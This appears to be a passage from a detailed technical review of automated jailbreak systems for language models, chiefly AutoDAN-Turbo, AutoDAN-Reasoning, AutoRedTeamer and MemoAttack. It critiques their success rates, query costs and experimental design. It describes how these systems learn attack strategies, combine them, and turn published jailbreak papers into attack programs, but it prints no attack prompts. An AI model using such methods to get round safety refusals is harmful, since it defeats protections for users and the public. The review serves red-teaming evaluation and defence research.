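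| Llama 3 70B | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 41.4 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| Average | 37.5 | 48.9 | 52.5 |

Changing the attacker while keeping the same library raised the average by 11.4 points. Replacing the borrowed library with one more than three times as large, built partly with Gemma, added another 3.6 points. Having its own library also raised Llama 3 70B's average by 3.6 points across the same seven targets.

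Letting the borrowed library grow had a similarly modest effect. Success rates for the six new attackers rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points, with an average of 2.2. These gains are probably real, since the rates for Llama 2 7B, which added no strategies, moved by at most 0.3 points between the two tests. But the system had also practiced more on the test requests, so the new strategies may not explain the whole increase.

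Liu and colleagues conclude that the library transfers well, but their results would look much the same if it contributed little and each attacker model relied mainly on its own abilities. To tell these explanations apart, they would have needed to run each of the 49 pairs with an empty library and the same number of attempts. If Gemma 7B reached 45% without any strategies, the transferred library would add about four points. If it reached 20%, the library would account for more than half of Gemma's success.

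The warm-up, in which the attacker model works without strategies, could have partly answered the question, but it used different requests, and the paper does not report a success rate for them.

### Requests the system had not seen

The main test reuses the HarmBench requests that were used to build the library, so the attacker model could succeed by copying stored examples. To address this, Liu and colleagues tested the same library on requests from four other collections, and success rates fell by less than 4%. The drop should have been much larger if copying explained most of the original result, so this is good evidence that AutoDAN-Turbo is not simply replaying old prompts.

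The small drop doesn't show that the strategies carry over to new requests, because an attacker model with an empty library would also work on them. The new requests may also have been easier, which could hide some of the loss from moving to unfamiliar ones. One of their four sources was the work by Zou and colleagues that introduced AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. When Wen and colleagues later ran AutoDAN-Turbo on both benchmarks, its average success rate was higher on AdvBench than on HarmBench.

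### Adding seven human strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo needed human help to reach its highest published success rate on GPT-4-1106-turbo. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, Liu and colleagues raised the rate from 88.5% to 93.4% by adding the seven published strategies late in the run. Adding them at the start raised it only to 90.2%, a gain of about seven requests out of 400.

| Attacker | Target | No additions | Added at the start | Added late |
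|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 36.6 | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4-1106-turbo | 73.8 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | 34.3 | 36.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4-1106-turbo | 88.5 | 90.2 | 93.4 |

The 73.8% for Gemma 7B on GPT-4-1106-turbo contradicts the main results, which give 83.8% for the same attacker and target. If 83.8% is correct, adding the human strategies lowered the success rate in both cases, to 74.4% and 81.9%. The published average of 56.4% for Gemma 7B is consistent only with 83.8%, while the gains listed for the human strategies are consistent only with 73.8%. It is not possible to tell from the paper alone which figure is wrong. The other three comparisons do not depend on this figure, and all show improvements of about two points from early additions and four to five from late ones.

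### The price of a success

Liu and colleagues report that AutoDAN-Turbo, with its library already built, needed an average of 6.72 queries per success, compared with 52.56 for PAIR and 51.70 for TAP. All three attacks could make up to 150 queries per request.

These averages leave out the failures. Liu and colleagues point out that including them would raise the counts for PAIR and TAP further, since both fail more often. That is true, but AutoDAN-Turbo's count would also rise steeply, and its relative advantage would shrink. On Llama 2 7B, it needed 13.76 queries per success and PAIR needed 88.55. If every failed attack used all 150 queries, the average per request becomes

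$$0.366 \times 13.76 + 0.634 \times 150 \approx 100$$

for AutoDAN-Turbo, and about 142 for PAIR. What looked like a sixfold saving is then a saving of less than a third. On GPT-4-1106-turbo, where AutoDAN-Turbo rarely failed, the same calculation gives 29 queries against 111, which is still a large difference.

The low query counts also make it unclear how often the library was involved. On Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro, successful attacks took fewer than three queries on average, and the first query for any request uses no stored strategy. The library therefore guided fewer than two prompts per success on average, and none when the first attempt worked. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the first attempt worked.

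If the counts are right, a ready-made library should do well even with few queries. On Gemma 7B, successful attacks took 2.82 queries on average, so at most 18% of them can have needed more than ten. With an overall success rate of 63.0%, this implies that at least 51% of all attacks succeeded within ten queries. While the system was still building its library, the success rate at ten queries was 18.8%.

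Building the library also takes queries, which the average of 6.72 does not include. The lifelong stage can take up to 300,000 (400 × 5 × 150), and the warm-up adds another 7,500. Early stopping lowers the real total, though it is hard to say by how much. However, the appendix on query budgets only covers budgets up to 50,000 queries, and at that budget the success rates match those of the main test.

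On GPT-4-1106-turbo, AutoDAN-Turbo uses about 82 fewer queries per request than PAIR, counting failures as above. If building the strategy library took 57,500 queries including the warm-up, the savings would offset them after about 700 requests. At the upper limit of 307,500 queries, this would take about 3,700 requests. A developer who tests several models on thousands of requests could make up for the initial queries, and anyone who receives a finished library avoids them. For a single run through HarmBench, PAIR would use fewer queries overall but find far fewer jailbreaks.

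### The JailbreakSkill re-run

In August 2026, Wen and colleagues used AutoDAN-Turbo as a baseline for JailbreakSkill, their own system for revising stored attack methods. They attacked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and allowed ten calls to the target model per request. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 33.6% of requests on AdvBench and 29.6% on HarmBench. TAP, which AutoDAN-Turbo had beaten by more than 30 points in the original paper, reached 70.9% and 54.6%.

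Wen and colleagues repeated the test on five of the models with up to thirty calls. The averages below cover these five models at both call limits. The ReNeLLM attack rewords requests and nests them inside other tasks.

| Attack | AdvBench, 10 calls | AdvBench, 30 calls | HarmBench, 10 calls | HarmBench, 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5 | 52.5 | 17.9 | 39.7 |
| TAP | 62.8 | 75.1 | 39.8 | 51.1 |
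| ReNeLLM | 41.1 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 63.5 |
| PAIR | 33.2 | 46.5 | 33.2 | 43.5 |

AutoDAN-Turbo gained the most from the larger budget and overtook PAIR on AdvBench, but it remained well behind TAP on both benchmarks.

In the re-run, AutoDAN-Turbo probably had to build its library within its call budget. Wen and colleagues don't mention a library built in advance, and their settings also suggest this. They list two warm-up iterations, three lifelong iterations and a maximum of six iterations. If this means five rounds of up to six attempts each, the total is exactly the thirty calls allowed. The original system made up to 150 attempts at each request in the warm-up alone.

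On this reading, the first twelve calls belonged to the warm-up. If the same settings applied to the ten-call test, AutoDAN-Turbo never used its library there, and the test measured Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker model for all the baselines, working largely on its own. A weak result under these conditions is little evidence of how well a mature library would perform. It is also roughly in line with the original paper's results, where AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 12.2% at ten queries and 36.1% at 25 while it was still learning.

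The library could have started to help between ten and thirty calls. Repetition alone would also raise the success rate over that range, but only up to a limit. If the chance of success on a given request stays the same from one attempt to the next, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@30}\le 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@10})^3$$

Nine of AutoDAN-Turbo's ten results, on five models and two benchmarks, are below this limit or within a percentage point of it. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HarmBench, where the success rate rose from 10.3% to 51.8%, although repetition alone could have raised it only to 27.8%. Either AutoDAN-Turbo learned something useful about that model, or the two runs differed in some other way. Learning may have helped elsewhere too, since three of the nine results were right at the limit, and differences in difficulty between requests usually keep the rate well below it. Still, most of the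 improvement could have come from more attempts.

The attacker model probably doesn't explain the low rates, because the original attack did well with Gemma 7B, which is about the same size. But the evaluator was stricter, as Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. With this threshold, the gap between success rate and usefulness almost disappears on AdvBench, where AutoDAN-Turbo averaged a 52.5% success rate and a StrongREJECT-style score of 0.53 at thirty calls.

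The re-run's implementation of AutoDAN-Turbo is also in some doubt. Wen and colleagues ran all the baselines in OpenRT, a collection of 37 attacks from the same Shanghai laboratory. The paper describing the collection, *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classifies AutoDAN-Turbo as a method guided by a genetic algorithm and gradients. AutoDAN-Turbo uses neither, and the label may result from confusion with AutoDAN, an earlier attack that does use a genetic algorithm. A wrong label in a table does not mean that the program is wrong, but the implementation is worth checking before relying on the re-run.

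The methods used different amounts of computation even when they made the same number of target calls. In the ten-call test, for each request, TAP made about 39 calls to models that write or screen prompts, compared with about 18 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 7 for PAIR. Some of TAP's lead may come from the work it does before contacting the target.

### Other re-runs

Later results depend heavily on the target model. *Fair ASR*, also from August 2026, reports an average success rate of 61.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo over five models, compared with 27.7% for the older AutoDAN. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 92.0% and 89.5% on two Llama 3.1 models and 72.5% on GPT-4o, but only 38.5% and 16.0% on two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. These results are much closer to the original paper's than to those from the JailbreakSkill re-run, and suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo can still be a strong attack on models with weaker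 defences.

Researchers who re-run the attack also have to decide whether building the library should count towards its budget. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026) leaves construction out. The researchers had AutoDAN-Turbo build its library from 150 HarmBench requests with Llama 2 7B, then kept the library fixed and limited every attack to the same number of target queries. This is closer to how Liu and colleagues meant the system to work, though it favours AutoDAN-Turbo over attacks that need no preparation. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's published settings for a similar reason, since a uniform budget can move a method away from the conditions it was designed for.

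The library in *Diagnose Before You Refine* had 55 strategies. Liu and colleagues got 21 when they used Llama 2 7B, despite working through far more requests. Library size therefore seems to depend on the implementation as well as the summarizer.

*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) re-runs the original attack on three models as the baseline for an extension that writes several candidate prompts per attempt. On one of the models, the extension succeeded only 26.1% of the time even when it chose the best of eight candidates, and the original attack did worse.

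## How AutoDAN-Reasoning spends more queries on a fixed library

At each attempt, AutoDAN-Turbo turns the strategies it has retrieved into a single prompt, so a good strategy can fail if the attacker model words that prompt badly. In October 2025, Xiaogeng Liu and Chaowei Xiao, who had both worked on AutoDAN-Turbo, proposed trying many prompts per attempt. Their extension, *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, uses the library published with the original system and adds nothing to it.

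This is a form of test-time scaling, which improves a model's results by spending more computation when it is used, without retraining it. Liu and Xiao tested two versions, best-of-N and beam search. Both work in turns, each of which replaces one attempt of the original attack.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N begins each turn by retrieving strategies as usual, based on the target's last answer. The attacker model writes *N* prompts from these strategies, the target answers all of them, and the scorer rates each answer. The system keeps only the prompt whose answer rated highest and uses that answer for the next retrieval.

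Before the next turn, the attacker model also receives the winning prompt and its result, which AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker model apparently does not. Liu and Xiao treat the original attack as best-of-N with *N* = 1, but if their baseline ran without this feedback, the feedback may account for some of the improvement at higher *N*.

The method only helps if the *N* prompts differ, which is hard to reconcile with the reported temperature of zero. AutoDAN-Turbo's warm-up has the same problem. Perhaps the zero temperature applied only to the target models, or the actual instructions asked for different prompts.

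### Beam search

Beam search tries combinations of strategies and keeps a shortlist, the "beam", of the *W* best so far. The system retrieves a pool of *K* strategies (*K* > *W*) and starts by trying *W* of them one at a time. It then pairs each strategy on the shortlist with every other strategy in the pool, has the attacker model write a prompt for each pair, and keeps the *W* pairs that score highest. It extends those pairs to triples in the same way, and continues until the combinations reach a maximum size *C*.

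With a pool of four strategies, a shortlist of two and a maximum combination size of two, the search first tries strategies 1 and 2 each on its own. It then tries 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 2+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The pair of 1 and 2 appears twice, and the pseudocode does not remove the duplicate. The search never tries 3+4, because neither strategy was on the first shortlist.

The paper is inconsistent about which prompt is selected for the turn. In the text, it is the best one found at any point in the search. In the pseudocode, it comes from the last shortlist, which contains only combinations of the largest size, so a pair of strategies that scored 4 would be selected over a single strategy that scored 9.

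The original attack could already combine strategies, but the attacker model decided how to combine them. Beam search instead specifies each combination and tests it on the target.

### Queries per turn

Best-of-N makes *N* queries per turn. For beam search, the count follows from the procedure. The first step makes *W* queries. To build combinations of size *c*, the system extends *W* combinations that each contain *c* − 1 strategies, so each has *K* − (*c* − 1) unused strategies to choose from. The total is

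$$Q = W + \sum_{c=2}^{C} W\,(K-c+1)$$

The paper reports *W* but not *K* or *C*, so the values of *K* and *C* in this table are only illustrative:

| *W* | *K* | *C* | Calculation | Queries per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 + 8 × 9 | 80 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 8 + 8 × 9 + 8 × 8 | 144 |

With *W* = 8, a search that combines strategies needs a pool of at least nine and makes at least 72 queries per turn, nine times as many as best-of-N with *N* = 8. Some of these queries are repeats. In the 80-query example, 28 of the 72 pairs duplicate another pair.

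Each query also requires one call each to the attacker model and the scorer, so a turn with 80 queries takes 240 model calls. Liu and Xiao name the extra computation as the main limitation of their approach but do not report how many queries or turns the attacks used. With AutoDAN-Turbo's original limit of 150 attempts, a request that never succeeded would take 1,200 queries at *N* = 8 and more than 10,000 at *W* = 8.

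### Results on three targets

The experiments used HarmBench's 400 requests and evaluated the results with its classifier. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was both the attacker and the scorer. The targets were two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (*N* = 1) | 67.8 | 68.9 | 21.2 |
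| Best-of-N, *N* = 2 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 22.4 |
| Best-of-N, *N* = 4 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| Best-of-N, *N* = 8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 26.1 |
| Beam search, *W* = 2 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 26.8 |
| Beam search, *W* = 4 | 76.4 | 83.6 | 28.0 |
| Beam search, *W* = 8 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 33.7 |

Both methods improved on the baseline for every target. The largest absolute gain was 15.6 percentage points, for beam search on Llama-3.1-70B. On o4-mini, beam search gained 12.5 points, which the abstract describes as a relative improvement of nearly 60%.

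These gains show that a single prompt per turn missed some successful attacks. The library may not be why the extra prompts succeeded, because the experiments include no run with an empty library, and DeepSeek-R1 might also have improved with eight prompts per turn and no strategies. The experiments also never gave the baseline the extra queries as additional turns, so they don't test whether choosing among parallel prompts works better than continuing the original attack.

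Best-of-N soon levelled off. Doubling *N* from 4 to 8 doubled the queries per turn but added only 0.8 points on each Llama model and 1.2 on o4-mini. On o4-mini, nearly three quarters of requests still failed at *N* = 8. If the baseline attack had the same independent chance of success on every request, eight complete runs of it would succeed at least once on

$$1-(1-0.212)^8 \approx 85\%$$

of requests. The observed 26.1% suggests that requests differ greatly in difficulty, and that rewording the same few strategies seldom helps with the hard ones.

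### Did combining strategies help?

Liu and Xiao compare best-of-N at *N* = 8 with beam search at *W* = 8 and conclude that beam search excels at finding strategies that work better together. Beam search did find more successes in these runs, but the comparison cannot show that combining strategies was the reason, because beam search also made at least nine times as many queries per turn and tried more of the library. Before combining any strategies, beam search with *W* = 8 tries eight different ones, whereas best-of-N writes all eight prompts from the same retrieved list.

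On the Llama models, the extra queries alone could explain the difference. Suppose every further doubling of *N* had added as much as the step from 4 to 8. The success rates for best-of-N with 80 prompts would then be:

| Target model | Best-of-N, *N* = 80 (extrapolated) | Beam search, *W* = 8 (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| o4-mini | 30.1 | 33.7 |

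This is a crude estimate from a single doubling, and the real gains would probably shrink as *N* grows. The measured differences on the Llama models are also small. Beam search's 2.5-point lead on Llama-3.1-70B is ten requests out of 400, and two independent runs could easily differ by that much by chance. The 7.6-point lead on o4-mini is harder to attribute to chance.

On the Llama models, the results for the narrowest beam count against combining strategies. With *W* = 2, beam search makes at least six queries per turn, but its success rate was more than ten points below that of best-of-N with four. Compared with best-of-N at *N* = 8, its success rate was 11.3 and 11.7 points lower on the Llama models and 0.7 points higher on o4-mini. Both settings would make eight queries per turn if the pool had four strategies and the search stopped at pairs. Beam search may have done worse on the Llama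 models because the pseudocode discards successful single strategies in favour of larger combinations. It may also be that a prompt following two prescribed strategies is often worse than one in which the attacker model chooses what to use.

A fair test would give each method the same number of queries. If beam search makes 80 per turn, one control would use 80 prompts based on the usual retrieved strategies, and another would use 80 prompts spread over beam search's pool of ten strategies, with one strategy per prompt. The first control would measure the effect of the extra queries, and the second would add the effect of trying more strategies. If beam search still did better than both, combining strategies would probably explain the difference.

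*Red-TTT* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different attack, which updates the attacker model's weights between rounds. The control starts from the same attacker model and gets the same 120 prompts per request, but its weights stay fixed. *Red-TTT* also reports results separately for the requests on which the control failed. Reporting beam search results this way would show whether strategy combinations succeed on requests where repeated prompting fails, or only succeed sooner on easier ones.

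### An outdated library or a harder target

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 68.9% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B but only 21.2% of requests to o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, six months after the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. AutoDAN-Reasoning does not report which models the published library was learned on. If they were the models in the original paper, the library contains strategies that worked on Llama 3, which is closely related to Llama 3.1, but none learned from o4-mini.

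The low rate could therefore mean that the library is out of date, or that o4-mini resists most attacks, including new ones. The difference matters to developers because a low success rate from an outdated library would make a model look safer than it is. Beam search achieved more than 21.2% with the same old library, so that rate was not the attacker's limit. Its larger relative improvement on o4-mini could mean that the stored gains had become a poor guide to which strategies to try, since beam search tests more of them on the target itself. But the extra queries could also have produced this pattern.

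To separate the two explanations, researchers could attack o4-mini with three libraries: an empty one, the published one, and a new one built by the same procedure against o4-mini. The attacker model, scorer, evaluator and number of queries would stay the same, and the test requests would be ones that neither library had been built on. The likely interpretations are:

| Result on o4-mini | Interpretation |
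|---|---|
| The new library does much better than the published one | The published library is outdated |
| Both libraries beat the empty one by a similar margin, but all rates are low | The old strategies still help, and the target is harder |
| All three do about equally badly | The target is harder, and neither library helps much |

Running the same test on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether a new library helps more on the newer model. The closest existing comparison is the transfer test by Liu and colleagues, in which further learning on other targets added only about two points on average. But all the targets in that test came from the same period as the library, so it provides little evidence of how well an old library works on newer models.

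*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) offers some evidence on a related problem, how to order a fixed set of attacks. The researchers ranked 30 published attacks by past success rate and allowed five attempts per request. Attacks tried in this order succeeded on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2, but on only 19% when the researchers added Llama Guard, a separate model that screens for harmful content.

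They then had a language model choose the order of attacks for each request, and adjusted it based on which had worked on earlier requests. This raised the success rate with the guard to 34.6%, recovering about 16 of the 58 points lost. Without the guard, the same method gained less than three points, so most of the recovery probably came from correcting an outdated ranking. The remaining loss could come from a harder target or a still-imperfect order. Because the method only rearranges existing attacks, the experiment can't measure how much newly learned ones would have added.

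## How AutoRedTeamer adds attacks from research papers

AutoRedTeamer gets new attacks from published research, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo's library can grow only from prompts its own attacker model has written or strategies a person supplies. One AutoRedTeamer agent searches for papers on jailbreaking, writes programs that carry out their methods, and adds the programs that work to a toolbox. Another agent writes test cases, picks attacks from the toolbox, and runs them on the target model.

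Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in a March preprint, *AutoRedTeamer*. The later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has the same headline figures in its abstract.

### From a paper to the toolbox

The toolbox started with four attacks devised by people: PAIR, a method of disguising sensitive words, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and a prompt by an expert jailbreaker. To find another, the agent queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, for recent work that differs from the attacks it already has. It scores each paper for novelty, difference from the existing attacks and reported success, and drops papers that score below a threshold.

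For each remaining paper, the agent considers whether the attack would work without access to the target's weights. If so, it writes a proposal in a fixed format that covers the weakness the attack exploits, why the attack should work, and how to implement and test it. The agent can also combine principles from several papers into a new attack. Zhou and colleagues mention retrieving only metadata and abstracts, so it is unclear how much information the agent has about a method when it proposes it.

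Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turns the proposal into a Python program that takes a test case and returns a rewritten one. All the programs have the same interface, so the system can apply one attack to the output of another.

Finally, the agent tries the program on part of HarmBench. If fewer than 30% of the attempts succeed, the agent revises the program and tests it again. An attack that reaches 30% without garbling the requests enters the toolbox, along with its initial success rate. Zhou and colleagues say that the agent added eight attacks this way, although their appendix lists 13. Most reimplement published ideas such as role-play and emotional manipulation, and the researchers label two as novel.

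The 30% threshold is a weak test of whether an attack is worth adding, because an attack can pass even if it succeeds only on requests where the toolbox's existing attacks already succeed. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts a change to its system's attack instructions only if the new version beats the current one on held-out requests.

The check probably also used few requests. Zhou and colleagues count 82 language-model calls for the whole stage of adding attacks. If that includes the tests, each of the eight attacks got at most about ten requests. An attack with a true success rate of 15% would then have an 18% chance of succeeding at least three times out of ten, and another chance to do so after each revision.

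In the pseudocode, the agent tests new attacks on the model that the system will later attack. This is very unlikely to have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the finished system succeeded on only 28% of requests, and a single attack would have needed a higher success rate than that to be added to the toolbox. Presumably the agent tested the attacks on a model that was easier to attack, and the researchers reused the resulting toolbox on Claude.

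### Choosing attacks from memory

The attacking agent can start from a specific request or from a broad category such as hate speech, which it breaks into scenarios and test cases. For each test case, a language model called the Strategy Designer selects one attack. The system applies it, sends the result to the target, and has another model rate the answer. If the attack fails, the Strategy Designer picks another, which the system applies on top of the earlier ones. The system also checks test cases for relevance and replaces those that have drifted too far from the original subject.

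The Strategy Designer uses three memories. A long-term memory stores past test cases with the attacks chosen for them, and the system searches it for cases similar to the current one. AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, searches by the target's last answer. A second memory keeps running statistics for each attack: its success rate, how many queries it needs and how often the system has used it. A short-term memory lists the attacks already applied to the current test case. The system also uses these records to calculate how often combinations of attacks have succeeded.

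Unlike the gains stored in AutoDAN-Turbo's library, the running statistics reflect failures, each of which lowers an attack's success rate.

No formula weighs success against cost. The Strategy Designer reads the statistics, follows written instructions about balancing them, and explains its choice. Suppose it has three attacks to choose from, with these invented records:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per use | Uses so far | Queries per success |
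|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 40 | 33 |
| B | 40% | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 50% | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The last column is the queries per use divided by the success rate. A has the highest success rate, but B needs far fewer queries per success. Even trying B and then C would take at most seven queries, and if their chances of success were independent, one of them would succeed 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time.

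The Strategy Designer would probably choose C, because it is instructed to favour attacks used fewer than ten times over the most successful ones until their true success rates become clearer. If C then succeeded only once in its next six uses, its success rate would fall to 30% and its queries per success would rise to 17, making B look like the better choice.

These statistics can mislead because an attack that the system usually tries second is mostly used on cases where another attack has failed, so it looks weaker than it is. It is also hard to tell which attack in a successful sequence caused the success. Zhang and colleagues credit only the tool used immediately before the success, because crediting every tool in the sequence would favor those the attacker model already tends to use.

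### Results on four targets

For the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 240 HarmBench requests and switched off the part of the system that writes test cases. They used GPT-4o as the evaluator and gave it HarmBench's grading instructions. These success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those in the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, which used HarmBench's own classifier. In one comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed which model appeared more robust.

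The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of language-model calls per test case in brackets. These counts include calls to the models that write and refine the prompts.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 (14) | 69 (16) | 96 (9) | 28 (12) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67 (8) | 76 (6) | 96 (3) | 2 (258) |
| TAP | 60 (762) | 66 (683) | 88 (632) | 5 (723) |
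| PAIR | 60 (26) | 53 (27) | 81 (25) | 4 (25) |
| Expert's prompt alone | 63 | 37 | 91 | 14 |

AutoRedTeamer clearly led on Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tied with AutoDAN-Turbo on Mixtral, and lost to it by seven points on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the expert's prompt, which was in the toolbox from the start, reached half of AutoRedTeamer's success rate by itself, although Zhou and colleagues describe their system as the only one with more than trivial success on that model.

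The 46% reduction in computation claimed in the abstract matches the difference between 14 calls for AutoRedTeamer and 26 for PAIR on Llama-3.1-70B. However, the number of calls is evidently a poor guide to how long an attack takes. On that model, AutoRedTeamer took 4 hours and 25 minutes, PAIR took 1 hour and 36 minutes, and TAP took 6 hours and 14 minutes.

AutoRedTeamer saves calls over AutoDAN-Turbo mainly in preparation. AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer calls per test case on three of the four targets, but Zhou and colleagues put the number of calls needed to build its library at 60,000, compared with 82 for their system. The 60,000 figure equals 400 requests times 150 attempts, so it may be a maximum that ignores early stopping. Even so, reading about an attack clearly takes far fewer calls than finding one through tens of thousands of attempts.

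A separate experiment tested whether AutoRedTeamer could work from risk categories alone. Zhou and colleagues gave it 314 categories from AIR, a taxonomy of risks named in government regulations and company policies, and compared its test cases with human-curated ones for the same categories. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 90% with AutoRedTeamer's test cases and 21% with the human-curated prompts. Much of the difference probably arises because AutoRedTeamer refined its test cases against the target, while the human-curated prompts stayed fixed. Zhou and colleagues also claim that its test cases match the human ones in diversity, but their evidence is a plot of prompts from three categories.

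### Removing the memory and the added attacks

Two ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system, test what the memory and the new attacks contribute:

| Version | Target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | GPT-4o | 69 |
| No memory | GPT-4o | 43 |
| Random choice of attacks | GPT-4o | 12 |
| Full system | Llama-3.1-70B | 82 |
| Only the attacks the agent added | Llama-3.1-70B | 78 |
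| Only the four starting attacks | Llama-3.1-70B | 75 |

Removing the memory lowered the attack success rate by 26 percentage points and raised the number of calls from 16 to 24. The AutoDAN-Turbo experiments lack this kind of comparison. The result suggests that stored experience can matter a great deal, but the test removed the whole memory at once, so it can't show whether the past cases or the running statistics helped more.

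The weaker versions also did surprisingly badly. On GPT-4o, PAIR alone succeeded on 53% of requests, more than AutoRedTeamer without its memory. Choosing attacks at random succeeded on only 12%, although three of the starting attacks succeeded on between 37% and 53% by themselves. This is probably because the system applies each new attack on top of the last, and a poor combination can make a request unintelligible. Some of the memory's apparent benefit may therefore come from avoiding this damage. Testing a version that returns to the original request after each failure would show how much.

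The added attacks made a smaller difference, raising the full system's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B by seven points to 82%, or about 17 more requests out of 240. The text of the preprint gives 86% instead, which would make the gain 11 points. Both figures are uncertain because success rates on this benchmark vary between the preprint's experiments. For example, one starting attack has a success rate of 32% on Llama-3.1-70B in the main results and 40% in the appendix.

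Zhou and colleagues report individual results for three of the attacks that the agent added, which succeeded on between 31% and 48% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B. When the toolbox held only added attacks, the system succeeded on 78%. An agent can therefore build a useful toolbox from the literature without people writing any of the attack programs, although most of the ideas still come from people.

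Another result casts doubt on whether the full system was necessary for its success on Llama-3.1-70B. Zhou and colleagues took the ten best combinations from the memory and applied each one to all the requests. The best was a pair of starting attacks, which succeeded on 83%. That figure is probably slightly high, since the pair was the best of ten on the same requests that the system had learned from. Still, a fixed pair of human-designed attacks did about as well as the full system, which chose from a larger set of attacks for each request. On this target, the memory may have been most useful for finding a good combination that the system could then have used on every request.

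The agent also chose the human-written jailbreaks more often in the last tenth of the requests than in the first tenth, when its memory was nearly empty.

### Learning from publications

Zhou and colleagues argue that red teaming must keep up with new attacks, and that adding each one by hand takes too much work. They also point out that systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo look only for ways to word a prompt, while AutoRedTeamer's toolbox can hold any attack a program can carry out. An encoding scheme, for example, is easy to program but hard to discover by repeatedly asking a language model for persuasive prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo's gains from published techniques added by hand support this argument.

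Using a variety of attacks may also help against defences designed to stop a single attack. Zhou and colleagues tested one such defence, which adds a pre-optimised protective prompt to the target's input. It reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 60% to 7%, but AutoRedTeamer's only from 82% to 39%.

Other researchers have also used research papers this way. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang et al. (2025) had GPT-4o extract ideas from jailbreak papers to prepare their attacker model. Wen and colleagues drew JailbreakSkill's starting library from papers.

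The strongest evidence that agents can turn papers into working attacks comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, which used newer models than AutoRedTeamer. Its agents reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The reproductions' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That average is small partly because differences in both directions cancelled out, but the typical gap was still only 5.7 points. One agent checked each program against the paper line by line, and the researchers then compared the program's results with the published ones under matching conditions.

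An attack can pass AutoRedTeamer's 30% success threshold even if it differs from the one in the paper. AutoRedTeamer's version of one published rewording technique succeeded on 31% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B. The *Jailbreak Foundry* version succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o, close to the published 88%. The two tests used different target models and requests, but the programs also differ. The published method samples several rewordings, while Zhou and colleagues describe AutoRedTeamer's version as a single rewrite.

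Papers often leave out details like this. For five attacks, *Jailbreak Foundry* compared programs written from the paper alone with programs written from both the paper and the original code. Access to the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. An agent that relies on abstracts would presumably have even lower success rates, and might reject a good attack because it implemented the attack badly.

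The larger limitation is that AutoRedTeamer depends on published research for new attacks. It can combine published ideas, but it has nothing to start from if nobody has studied a type of weakness. Developers can also read the same papers and train their models against the attacks, so the attacks may become less effective over time. The system is therefore better suited to testing whether a model withstands known attacks than to estimating how well it would withstand unpublished ones.

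Zhou and colleagues list AutoRedTeamer's reliance on language models to implement attacks and possible biases in what the agent proposes as limitations. They also warn that the system may overfit to one model or evaluation method and give developers a false sense of security if they generalise too far from the results.

An agent that reads papers and runs code also creates a security risk for its operator. *Jailbreak Foundry* notes that a paper or code repository could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent, and recommends treating both as untrusted. Automation also makes published attacks easier to misuse, because a person no longer needs the skill or time to program them.

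## How MemoAttack revises and retires stored skills

AutoDAN-Turbo never removes anything from its library. Duplicates, lucky successes and strategies that newer models have learned to refuse all stay, and they can displace better entries from the attacker model's instructions, which have room for only a few. *SkillOps* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, calls such defects "skill technical debt". Agents are usually designed on the assumption that their library is in good order, which becomes less plausible as the library grows.

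MemoAttack, released in May 2026, puts each new strategy on probation, records how it performs, and retires it if its record becomes too weak. Wen and colleagues consider MemoAttack one of the systems closest to their own, JailbreakSkill.

### What a memory unit contains

MemoAttack stores each strategy as a memory unit, part of which the attacker model never sees:

| Part | Content | Shown to the attacker model |
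|---|---|---|
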